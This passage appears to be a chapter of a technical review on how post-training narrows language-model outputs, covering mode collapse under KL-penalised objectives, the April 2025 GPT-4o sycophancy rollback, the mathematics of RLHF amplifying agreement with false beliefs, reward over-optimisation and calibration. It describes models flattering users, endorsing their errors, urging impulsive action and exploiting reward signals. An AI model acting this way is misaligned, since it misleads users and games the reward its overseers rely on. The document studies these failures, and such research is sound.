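Some loss of diversity is welcome, since a model that stops answering "Sydney" in the Australian example becomes less diverse and more accurate. To separate this effect from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues computed semantic diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, once over all 16 answers and once over only the correct ones. The table compares the base model with the final Instruct model. The last column gives the drop among correct answers divided by the drop among all answers.

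| Task | All answers | Correct answers only | Share of the drop that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions with checkable constraints (IFEval) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| Algebra (MATH) | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| Geometry (MATH) | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
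| Programming problems (HumanEval) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

Removing errors accounted for almost all of the loss on HumanEval and almost none of the loss on IFEval. Karouzos and colleagues report broadly similar shares except on MBPP, where they describe 38 percent of the loss as real narrowing. Their measurements give 62 percent for the Instruct model and 65 percent for the Think model, so they may have swapped the shares for real narrowing and error removal. The comparison is also imperfect because a base model's correct answers come mostly from the easier problems.

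Repeated sampling becomes less useful when a model's correct answers become less varied. With its reasoning suppressed, the final Think model solved about 49 percent of the algebra problems, as did the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised accuracy by 7 percentage points for the Think model and 15 for the RL-Zero model, whose correct solutions were twice as diverse. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite misconceptions, this voting lowered the accuracy of every model, including the base model. Voting selects the most common answer even when it is wrong, as it would with "Sydney" in the Australian example.

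### A target that is narrow by construction

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) attribute the problem to the training objective. A mode is a peak of a distribution, here a good answer or a group of similar ones, and mode collapse is the loss of all but one or a few modes. They argue that, under common settings, the model that best meets the objective is a collapsed one, so more computation or better optimisation would not help.

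Their argument starts from the optimum of the KL-penalised objective. In the ratio between two answers to the same prompt, the normalising constant Z cancels, as it does in DPO:

p(y₁) / p(y₂) = [ p₀(y₁) / p₀(y₂) ] × exp( (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β ).

Suppose two answers are correct and the reference model writes the first nine times as often as the second. If a checker gives both a reward of 1, the exponential equals 1 and the ratio stays at 9 to 1 for any β. Weakening the penalty makes wrong answers less likely, but it doesn't make the second answer more likely relative to the first.

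A small difference in reward changes the ratio enormously. At β = 0.01, a gap of 0.1 multiplies it by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The ratio becomes roughly 200,000 to 1 if the common answer has the higher reward, and 1 to 2,400 if the rare one does. At β = 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues call common, the same gap multiplies the ratio by about 2.7 × 10⁴³. Reward models give continuous scores, and a gap of 0.1 may reflect only noise or a bias toward longer sentences.

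The two answers become equally likely only if the rarer one earns β × log 9 more reward, which is 0.022 at β = 0.01. The extra reward an unusual answer needs to overtake a familiar one therefore grows in proportion to the penalty weight β.

GX-Chen and colleagues show that, with a flexible model, both directions of the KL divergence allow optima with one mode or several, and both leave the ratio between equally rewarded answers unchanged. Some researchers have blamed the narrowing on the direction of the divergence and proposed reversing it, because the reversed form is thought to cover all the modes. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this belief comes from models too simple to match their target.

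### Rescaling the reward

Since the formula shows how much extra reward a rare answer needs, a developer can simply add it. GX-Chen and colleagues call their method Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It first sets a threshold for a good answer. Among the sampled answers above the threshold, it picks the one that the reference model finds most likely, called the anchor z. Every good answer y then receives the reward

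r(z) + β ( log p₀(z) − log p₀(y) ),

and all other rewards stay as they were. Putting this into the optimum cancels p₀(y), so every good answer gets the same probability. In the 9-to-1 example at β = 0.01, the common answer keeps its reward of 1 and the rare one gets 1.022.

In the simplest test, Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, had to write a random whole number that was either 1 or 2, with full reward for either. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up writing only one of the numbers, usually 1. In many runs with MARA, it wrote both almost equally often and still learned the required format. The ordinary runs probably narrowed the outputs more than the theory predicts. With equal rewards, the optimum preserves the starting ratio between 1 and 2, so a complete collapse suggests that training reinforced an early lead for one number, unless the starting model hardly ever wrote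 the other.

Results on creative questions were mixed. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B against one reward model and scored it with another. MARA scored 1.45 with the usual KL penalty and 1.60 with the reversed one, compared with 1.28 and 1.32 for two standard algorithms. It produced 4.1 and 4.6 functionally distinct answers, compared with 3.9 and 4.0, and each of these counts has an uncertainty of about 0.25. But its semantic diversity, measured with embeddings, was no higher than that of the standard algorithms and stayed below the level before training. In a drug-discovery test, where a model proposes molecules, MARA found on average 4 to 12 percent more unique high-scoring molecules, though their broader structural variety hardly changed.

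These results are consistent with MARA's design, which gives equal probability to individual texts. An idea with a hundred acceptable phrasings therefore still gets a hundred times the probability of an idea with one. The bonus also grows as an answer becomes less likely under the reference model, so MARA promotes a strange answer if a checker wrongly accepts it.

### Separating entropy from cross-entropy

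Another remedy changes the penalty. The KL divergence is a difference between two sums:

Σ p(y) log( p(y) / p₀(y) ) = Σ p(y) log p(y) − Σ p(y) log p₀(y).

The first sum is the negative of the model's entropy, so penalising it rewards a wide spread of answers. The second, including its minus sign, is a cross-entropy that penalises answers that are unlikely under the reference model. An ordinary KL penalty weights both terms by β. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) proposed weighting them separately in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*.

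If β remains the weight of the cross-entropy and η is the weight of the entropy, the optimum becomes proportional to

p₀(y)^(β/η) × exp( r(y)/η ).

GX-Chen and colleagues derive an equivalent formula. When η is twice β, the formula uses the square root of each reference probability, so the ratio between two equally rewarded answers falls from 9 to 1 to 3 to 1. In the Australian example, η = 0.5 and β = 0.25 give "Sydney" a probability of about 0.09 and the two correct answers about 0.50 and 0.41, compared with 0.12, 0.53 and 0.35 under the ordinary penalty with β = 0.5.

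The square root also makes bad answers more likely. A garbled sentence that was 10,000 times less likely than a fluent one becomes only 100 times less likely, and there are far more garbled sentences than fluent ones. The reward therefore has to exclude text that the reference model used to exclude.

### Models can also be too diverse

All these measurements use the base model as the standard, but a base model isn't necessarily as diverse as people. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, used human answers as the standard instead. Their measure is the collision probability, Σ p(y)², the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are the same. It is 0.38 for the base model in the Australian example. Dividing a model's collision probability by that of the human population gives a ratio of 1 if the two are equally diverse,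 above 1 if the model is too narrow and below 1 if it is too diverse.

They tested four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on three opinion surveys, asking each model to answer as a member of a given demographic group. Three models were too narrow, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth had a ratio close to 1. On programming problems, they measured similarity of program structure instead of exact matches. Two models were too narrow and two were too diverse, with ratios from 0.74 to 1.64.

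Supervised fine-tuning on human answers moved the ratios towards 1 from both sides, although small datasets sometimes moved them further away. The ratio for the model that started near 1 rose to 2.2 on one survey before falling back. Beyond about 3,000 survey examples, all 12 combinations of model and survey had medians within 10 percent of the human level.

Skobelev and colleagues explain this by showing that the gap between the two collision probabilities is at most the square root of the KL divergence of the human distribution from the model's. A divergence of 0.01, for example, limits the gap to 0.1. SFT drives this divergence towards zero because cross-entropy is strictly proper. Errors from too little data can raise or lower diversity, and more data reduces them. More preference data would not remove the narrowing that GX-Chen and colleagues describe, because the optimum itself is narrow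 in their setting.

### Data or objective?

The Olmo 3 results suggest that training data strongly affects how much SFT narrows a model's outputs. Training with the same next-token loss removed 62 percent of the base model's diversity when two teachers supplied the answers, then restored 24 points when it continued on broader data, so the loss does not always narrow a model. This fits the survey experiments, since SFT reproduces the spread of the data it imitates, and answers from two teachers with related training vary little. Karouzos and colleagues recommend using more teachers, which is plausible but untested because their two datasets also differ in prompts and format.

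DPO has the same theoretical optimum as the KL-penalised objective, so the theory applies to it more directly. DPO lowered diversity by 23 points in the Instruct lineage but only 4 in the Think lineage, which Karouzos and colleagues attribute to the Think models having little diversity left to lose. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Instruct model also lost a larger share of the diversity it had before DPO, 37 percent compared with 11 percent for the Think model. The two lineages also used different preference pairs, as the Instruct set added longer conversations and pairs judged by GPT models.

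The reinforcement learning stages are a weaker test because Olmo 3 used no KL penalty there. Without that penalty, a model can maximize expected reward even if its outputs lose all their diversity. The RL-Zero models kept 93 percent of their diversity, but they had also learned little on many tasks. They solved between 50 and 61 percent of the GSM8K problems, compared with 56 percent for the base model and 93 percent for the final Think model. Because they stopped so far from the optimum, their results are little evidence of how much diversity they would lose there.

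The two explanations are compatible, and the ratio formula connects them. If narrow SFT data makes a correct answer rare in the reference model, later training with equal rewards keeps that answer rare relative to the other correct answers, and training with unequal rewards can nearly eliminate it.

Karouzos and colleagues also suggest that the data determine when diversity falls but not how low it ends up, since both lineages finished near the same level. Two lineages are weak evidence for this, especially because one started from the other's weights. A better experiment would start every run from the same base model and test both narrow and broad SFT data with several preference objectives.

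### Losing other points of view

On PRISM, a set of conversations about values and contested topics, both final Olmo 3 models lost 78 percent of the base model's semantic diversity. That measure is based on embeddings, so it can't show whether any opinions disappeared, or which ones. The logical measure fell from 1.09 to 0.95 for the Instruct model but only to 1.04 for the Think model, whose answers still contradicted each other on balance. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether those contradictions reflected different viewpoints or incoherence.

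Preference training can turn a slight majority into near unanimity. If 55 percent of annotators prefer one view, the Bradley–Terry model gives it a reward advantage of log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. At β = 0.1, that advantage multiplies the view's odds by 7.4, and at β = 0.01 by more than 500 million.

A model that favours one view by default could still express another on request. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether models keep this ability after post-training. They used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, one for each end of a cultural scale such as individualism to collectivism. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 towards one end of each of six scales and, in separate runs, towards the other. At each checkpoint, they asked the models new questions, both neutrally and with an instruction to answer from a particular end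 of the scale.

After SFT, the models soon gave the answer favored by the side they were trained on to nearly every neutral question, even on topics absent from training. They also became steadily worse at following instructions to take the other side. DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama-3.1 had the same two effects, and a weaker KL penalty made the models even worse at following those instructions. This decline came later when the models answered in their own words, so some checkpoints could still argue for a view they no longer selected in multiple-choice questions.

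A model might fail because it refuses the instruction or because it can't identify which answer fits the requested view. Dierking and colleagues tested this by asking the models only to identify the matching answer. This ability declined along with steerability, and in most cases where a model didn't follow an instruction, it also didn't recognise the right answer. They then fine-tuned the final Llama models on recognition questions for both sides. After a few updates, recognition and steerability rose from near zero to over 90 percent, while the trained default largely remained. The recognition questions are worded similarly to the steering instructions, which may explain part of the gain.

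They also propose an objective that controls the default mix of perspectives. A developer specifies how often each perspective should appear, and training adds a second KL penalty, with weight κ, for departing from those frequencies. The optimum changes how often each perspective appears but keeps the distribution of answers within each perspective the same as under ordinary RLHF. If RLHF alone would produce two views at 99 to 1 and the target is an even split, the ratio becomes about 10 to 1 when κ equals β, the weight on the usual KL penalty, and about 1.6 to 1 when κ is nine times β.

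In practice, a language model classifies the stance of each sampled answer, and the penalty applies to the mix of stances across all relevant prompts rather than to each prompt separately. A model could therefore avoid the penalty by giving answers on one side for some questions and on the other side for the rest. In two preliminary trials with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the method concentrated answers on the rewarded side of one cultural scale and moved the mix on another scale closer to its target.

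## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: user approval against accuracy

Preference training can also push a model towards whatever its user already believes. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model endorses a user's stated or implied belief even though the belief is wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. The update had done well in tests before the release, and the users who tried it had seemed to like it.

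### The release and the rollback

OpenAI published a short account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in the week it withdrew the update, and a more detailed one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions for every conversation), and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Besides flattering people, the updated model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

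The update combined several changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals, and it believes that the changes together weakened the primary one, which had limited sycophancy. It also believes that users' ratings probably amplified the shift, because they can favour agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

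OpenAI knows first-hand what it changed, which tests it ran and why it launched the update, but its explanation of what made the model sycophantic is an inference, which it called an "early assessment". It published no measurements of sycophancy before and after the update, and no experiment that removed one change at a time. It also described users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differently in its two posts. In the first, it presented them as a normal part of training and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In the second, it described them as a reward signal introduced in this update. It is therefore unclear how much previous versions had learned from these ratings.

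Before the release, automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, as did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version while OpenAI tracked their ratings, preferences and usage. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and didn't mention sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. OpenAI gave the favourable test results more weight than the expert testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later described as wrong.

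OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to testers' impressions and to try some updates on volunteers first. OpenAI had said in its earlier post that it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback, but it did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

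### When preference training increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when preference training makes a model agree with false beliefs more often. They start from the optimum of the penalised objective, p(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Their β is the inverse of the one used here, so a larger β in their paper gives the reward more weight.

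Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let A(y) be 1 if the answer y endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. Then

change in the rate of agreement = Cov( A(y), exp(r(y)/β) ) / Z.

The covariance is computed over answers sampled from the starting model, before preference training. It is positive if answers that agree with the user tend to have higher values of exp(r/β) than those that correct the user. Z is always positive, so agreement rises exactly when the covariance is positive.

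Suppose a user believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the starting model agrees 30 percent of the time and corrects the user otherwise. The reward is 1 for agreeing and 0.5 for correcting, and β is 0.5. Training multiplies the weight of agreement by e², or 7.39, and the weight of correction by e, or 2.72. The new weights are 0.3 × 7.39 = 2.22 and 0.7 × 2.72 = 1.90, so the trained model agrees about 54 percent of the time, which is 2.22 / (2.22 + 1.90).

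Because of the exponential, average rewards can wrongly predict whether agreement will rise or fall. Suppose agreement still earns 1, but a quarter of the corrections are excellent and earn 2 while the rest earn 0. The average for corrections is still 0.5. Under weak pressure, at β = 2, agreement rises slightly, from 30 to 33 percent. Under stronger pressure, at β = 0.5, it falls to 18 percent, because the exponential gives so much weight to the excellent corrections. A few very highly rewarded sycophantic answers would have the opposite effect. A developer can therefore reliably predict the direction of the change from average rewards alone only when the pressure is weak.

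The effect also depends on the starting model. Shapira and colleagues point out that it nearly disappears if the model is confident enough of the facts that it hardly ever agrees. With rewards of 1 and 0.5 and β at 0.5, a starting agreement rate of 1 percent rises only to 2.7 percent. But under stronger pressure, with β at 0.1, the same 1 percent rises to 60 percent.

The formula also shows how changes that each look harmless could together make a model sycophantic, as OpenAI suspects happened. In the invented example below, the original reward is 0.5 higher for correction than for agreement, and each of two changes shifts this difference by 0.3 towards agreement. The starting model agrees 30 percent of the time, and β is 0.1.

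| Training reward | Advantage of agreeing | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.5 | 0.3% |
| With either change alone | −0.2 | 5.5% |
| With both changes | +0.1 | 54% |

A team that tested each change alone would find agreement far below the starting model's rate. Only the combination makes agreeing the better-paid answer.

### How annotators' choices enter the reward

A reward model learns its scores from people's choices, so Shapira and colleagues traced the higher reward for agreement back to the annotators. Only comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting answer matter for this. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the annotators correctly, the average log-odds that they prefer the agreeing answer in these pairs equals the difference between the average rewards of agreeing and correcting answers. The difference of 0.5 in the example therefore requires only that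 annotators prefer the agreeing answer 62 percent of the time.

Agreeing answers can win most of their comparisons with correcting answers and still get a lower average reward, because a few answers that almost always lose can outweigh many that win slightly more often than they lose. Suppose 90 percent of the agreeing answers win 60 percent of their comparisons, and the rest are so bad that they win only 1 percent. Agreeing answers then win 54 percent overall, but their average log-odds of winning are slightly negative, so the learned reward favours correction on average.

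Annotators may prefer answers that agree with the user because agreement seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. If they share the mistake, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but do not test it. Thumbs ratings are an example of this setup, since they come from the people who asked the questions.

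Evidence on how strongly people favour agreement is mixed. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer annotators chose, although truthfulness also counted in an answer's favour. The paper also tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. The model scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45 percent of the time. Sharma and colleagues had picked each sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts for its high reward, so ordinary sycophantic answers would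 probably do worse.

Agreeing with a user is also often appropriate. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to classify users' claims as valid, invalid or contested, among other labels, and to score how far each answer agreed with them. They examined HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena collects votes from people who put their own prompts to two anonymous models. Community Alignment collects judgements from annotators in five countries to study diverse values. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more than the other answer, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

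| Claim in the prompt | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it is for agreement with claims that deserve it. But Chatbot Arena voters strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured correction. This fits the conjecture about people judging answers to their own prompts, though the datasets also differ in their instructions, prompts and participants. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that even appropriate agreement in the data could teach a model that agreement is generally rewarded.

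Replacing people with an automated judge does not necessarily remove the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model using judges whose instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. The model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than when it was trained using judges whose instructions suppressed those values. The researchers had searched for values likely to have this effect, and values picked at random raised agreement in some cases and lowered it in others.

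### Testing reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They used factual questions in which the user either suggests an answer or objects to the model's first one with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. They scored the answers with three open reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, and the larger reward models did no better than the smallest.

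They then split the prompts by whether the agreeing or the correcting answer scored higher, and applied best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. As N grew, agreement rose on the prompts where the agreeing answer had scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. A model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than its SFT starting point. One weakness is that the agreeing and correcting answers came from different instructions, so they may also differ in warmth, confidence or length.

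*One Bias After Another* (2026) measures how often five reward models that had scored the correct answer highest switched to a wrong answer once the user suggested it. On multiple-choice school mathematics, the rate ranged from 25 to 87 percent. Removing an internal direction associated with agreement often lowered the rate, but for one model it raised the rate on mathematics from 76 to 89 percent.

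### Correcting the reward

The simplest repair is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that prevents training from increasing agreement:

λ = max( 0, β log( m₁ / m₀ ) ),

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the starting model's agreeing answers and m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. In the 30 percent example, m₁ is 7.39 and m₀ is 2.72, so λ is 0.5. Both kinds of answer then earn 0.5, and agreement stays at 30 percent. Of all models that agree no more often than the starting model, the one this produces is the closest, in KL divergence, to the result of ordinary RLHF.

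The correction does not remove existing sycophancy. It also needs a program that can detect agreement and identify false beliefs. A model trained to score well could learn to exploit that program's mistakes, for example by endorsing a claim through selective framing. Consistency training needs no such program because it only compares the model's own answers. Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal made best-of-N answers less sycophantic.

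### Reward over-optimisation

Sycophancy is one case of over-optimisation, in which answers get worse beyond some point even as their reward-model scores rise. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model instead and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its labels, then optimised answers against those models.

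The true reward first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas fit the results well:

true reward with best-of-N = d ( a − b d ),

true reward with reinforcement learning = d ( a − b log d ),

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model and the method. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, best-of-N sampling reaches its highest true reward at d = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. The KL penalty did not raise the true reward that a model could reach at a given divergence. It worked like stopping the training early, though Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend on their settings.

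The amount of preference data also limits the gain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that the improvement in true reward grows roughly in proportion to

√( min( log M, K ) ),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest KL divergence the developers allow. The formula fitted their experiments closely, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and up to 300,000 comparisons. Because of the logarithm, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by only about a quarter. Allowing a divergence much beyond log M adds risk without adding reward.

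More data would not have solved OpenAI's problem if users' ratings were biased. In both of these studies the labels come from the true reward, so learning them better always helps. But if users rate agreement highly, a better model of their ratings will also learn that bias better. The favourable A/B test suggests that the GPT-4o update increased approval, at least for a while. If so, the reward tracked users' immediate approval well enough, and the problem was the gap between that approval and both accuracy and users' longer-term interests.

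### Sycophancy that exists before preference training

Preference training is not the only source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic answers from the base model, after SFT and after preference training.

| Test | SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) | Olmo 3 (7 billion) | Tülu 3 (8 billion) |
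|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user objects | 66 → 53 → 48 | 78 → 61 → 64 | 59 → 51 → 45 |
| Shares the user's stated opinion | 71 → 92 → 92 | 72 → 80 → 82 | 72 → 85 → 92 |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 41 → 77 → 74 | 53 → 84 → 88 | 48 → 75 → 74 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Larger changes came earlier, between the base model and the end of SFT, when the scores for opinions and advice rose and models abandoned correct answers less often. In SmolLM3, most of the rise on opinions came during midtraining, before SFT. Midtraining also cut the rate of abandoning correct answers to about 25 percent, but SFT then raised it to 53 percent. Olmo 3's sharpest rise on opinions, 11.7 points, came later, during RLVR.

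Yang and colleagues also looked for the source in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activations that separates agreeing from disagreeing answers, and measured how strongly each dataset activates it. SFT and preference data activated it about equally on average in two of the three model families, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples. The preferred answers activated the direction more than the rejected ones in all three families, so the preference data still favoured agreement.

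These results are compatible with the covariance formula, under which preference training can raise or lower agreement depending on the reward. Preference training may still have contributed indirectly to the smaller models' sycophancy. Larger models that had already been through preference training wrote much of the SFT data, so the smaller models may have copied sycophancy that the larger models acquired in that training.

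The results also don't explain the GPT-4o incident. Yang and colleagues show where most of a model's sycophancy comes from, but OpenAI had to explain a sudden increase between two versions of the same model. A new reward can cause such an increase even if earlier training produced most of the sycophancy the model already had. New SFT data could also cause one, and OpenAI's posts don't rule that out.

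### What approval tests can detect

An A/B test or a comparison of two answers can show that people find a model unhelpful, dislike its tone or prefer its rival. Both are much worse at detecting a mistake that pleases the person judging the answer. In the Sydney example, training raised agreement from 30 to 54 percent and lowered the share of correct answers from 70 to 46 percent. If users prefer an agreeing answer to a correction 62 percent of the time, they will still prefer the new model in about 53 percent of comparisons. OpenAI's A/B tests also counted thumbs ratings, which the update used as a reward, so the tests and the training shared a bias.

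Public rankings have the same weakness. Chatbot Arena scores each model from users' votes. Voters write their own prompts and don't know which models they are comparing, so the questions are varied and a company's reputation can't sway them. But they often can't check the answers, and the votes on invalid moral claims show that some voters reward agreement with their own errors. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) identifies another risk, that models overfit to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

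Companies can also optimise directly for votes. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Chatbot Arena let a few preferred companies, including Meta, Google and Amazon, test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the highest score by about 100 points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning 64 percent of comparisons instead of 50. This is best-of-N sampling applied to whole models. It favours versions that voters prefer, but also versions that scored well by chance, and if voters reward agreement, it also selects for sycophancy.

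To detect sycophancy, testers need prompts for which they already know whether the user is right. They also need more than one test, since SFT made Tülu 3 give up correct answers less often but agree with users' opinions more often. A test that penalises all agreement would favour a model that contradicts everybody. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore labelled the validity of the claim in each of their 3,298 prompts and counted agreement as a failure only where the model should have objected. Their automated grader agreed with the majority view of three of the researchers on 92 percent of 299 answers.

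When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a user profile directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. Testing each question in an empty conversation may therefore underestimate sycophancy in a product that stores information about its users.

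## Calibration, hallucination and how tests are graded

A model can give a wrong answer that no user suggested, and the user then relies on the model's confidence to judge whether the answer is correct. Calibration measures how well that confidence matches the model's accuracy. When a calibrated model gives answers a probability of 80 percent, about 80 percent of them are correct.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) plots GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training, using the probabilities the model gave to options A to D on part of MMLU. The pretrained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, with an expected calibration error of 0.007. After post-training, the error rose to 0.074.

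To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), testers group answers by confidence and take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. They then average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90 percent confidence and gets 48 right, and gives 40 answers with 60 percent confidence and gets 24 right. The gaps are 0.1 and 0, and the first group contains 60 percent of the answers, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06.

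Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, describe two weaknesses of expected calibration error (ECE). The result depends on how testers group answers by confidence, and a model can get an ECE near zero by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, which doesn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score, a strictly proper scoring rule, avoids the second problem. Most users see only the confidence a model states in words, such as "I am 80% sure". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also point out that these statements can be badly calibrated when the model's token probabilities are well calibrated, or the reverse.

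Calibration also differs between generations of models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compares GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. It reports that GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93 percent of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55 percent of the time.

### Why prediction favours calibration and reward need not

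Cross-entropy is strictly proper, so a model at its optimum would be calibrated. Real models fall short of the optimum, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that a basic form of calibration requires much less. Suppose a model gives a total probability of 0.9 to a group of answers that make up only 70 percent of the text. Scaling that group down to 0.7, and the other answers up to 0.3, lowers the cross-entropy by 0.15 nats. The model can make this adjustment without learning any new facts, so training should remove such gaps if the network is flexible enough.

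Rewarding right answers doesn't keep a model calibrated. Suppose a model can't tell apart a set of questions, each with two possible answers, where A is right 70 percent of the time and B is right the rest of the time. A calibrated predictor gives A a probability of 0.7, so its sampled answers are right 58 percent of the time. If the model is then trained with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. With a KL penalty of weight β = 0.1 for moving away from the calibrated predictor, the optimum multiplies the odds of A by e⁴, or about 55. The model then gives A a probability of 0.99 and is right almost 70 percent of the time. Its accuracy has risen, but the probability it gives A no longer matches how often A is right.

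The checker in this example makes no mistakes, so better reward data wouldn't restore calibration. A learned reward can add bias if annotators prefer answers that sound certain.

### Facts that appear only once

Calibration can lead a model to hallucinate, which means writing plausible but false statements. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider sentences that report what a named person ate for lunch, where, and why. Such sentences are common, so a good predictor has to give them a reasonable probability. But if a model makes one up, it is almost certainly false.

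They turned this into a lower bound with an old statistical estimate. The share of facts that appear exactly once in a sample is close to the probability that the next fact will be new. If a million training documents contain one fact each, and 200,000 of those facts appear only once, about 20 percent of new documents will contain an unseen fact. A calibrated model must therefore give about 20 percent probability to statements it hasn't seen. It can't tell which of them are true, and the false ones far outnumber the true ones, so most of that probability goes to false statements.

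With a probability of at least 99 percent over possible training sets, the bound is

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 F/H − 7/√n,

where M is the share of facts seen once, n the number of documents, F the number of true facts of this kind and H the number of possible false ones. With M = 0.20, a miscalibration of 0.02, F/H = 0.00001 and n = 1,000,000, the model hallucinates in at least 17 percent of its statements of this kind.

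Kalai and Vempala assume that the training text contains no errors, that each document states at most one fact, and that the model writes without a prompt. They also assume that the facts are arbitrary, meaning that nothing in the training text makes one unseen statement much more likely to be true than another. The bound therefore gives no reason to expect mistakes in arithmetic, which follows rules, or in facts that the text repeats many times. It also doesn't explain why models have often invented references to books and articles, since most publications are mentioned in several places. Kalai and Vempala suggest other causes for these errors, such as a model's limited capacity.

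The "Sydney" error in the Australian example has a different cause, since the model is copying a mistake common in its training text. The bound applies to errors that would remain even if every sentence in that text were true.
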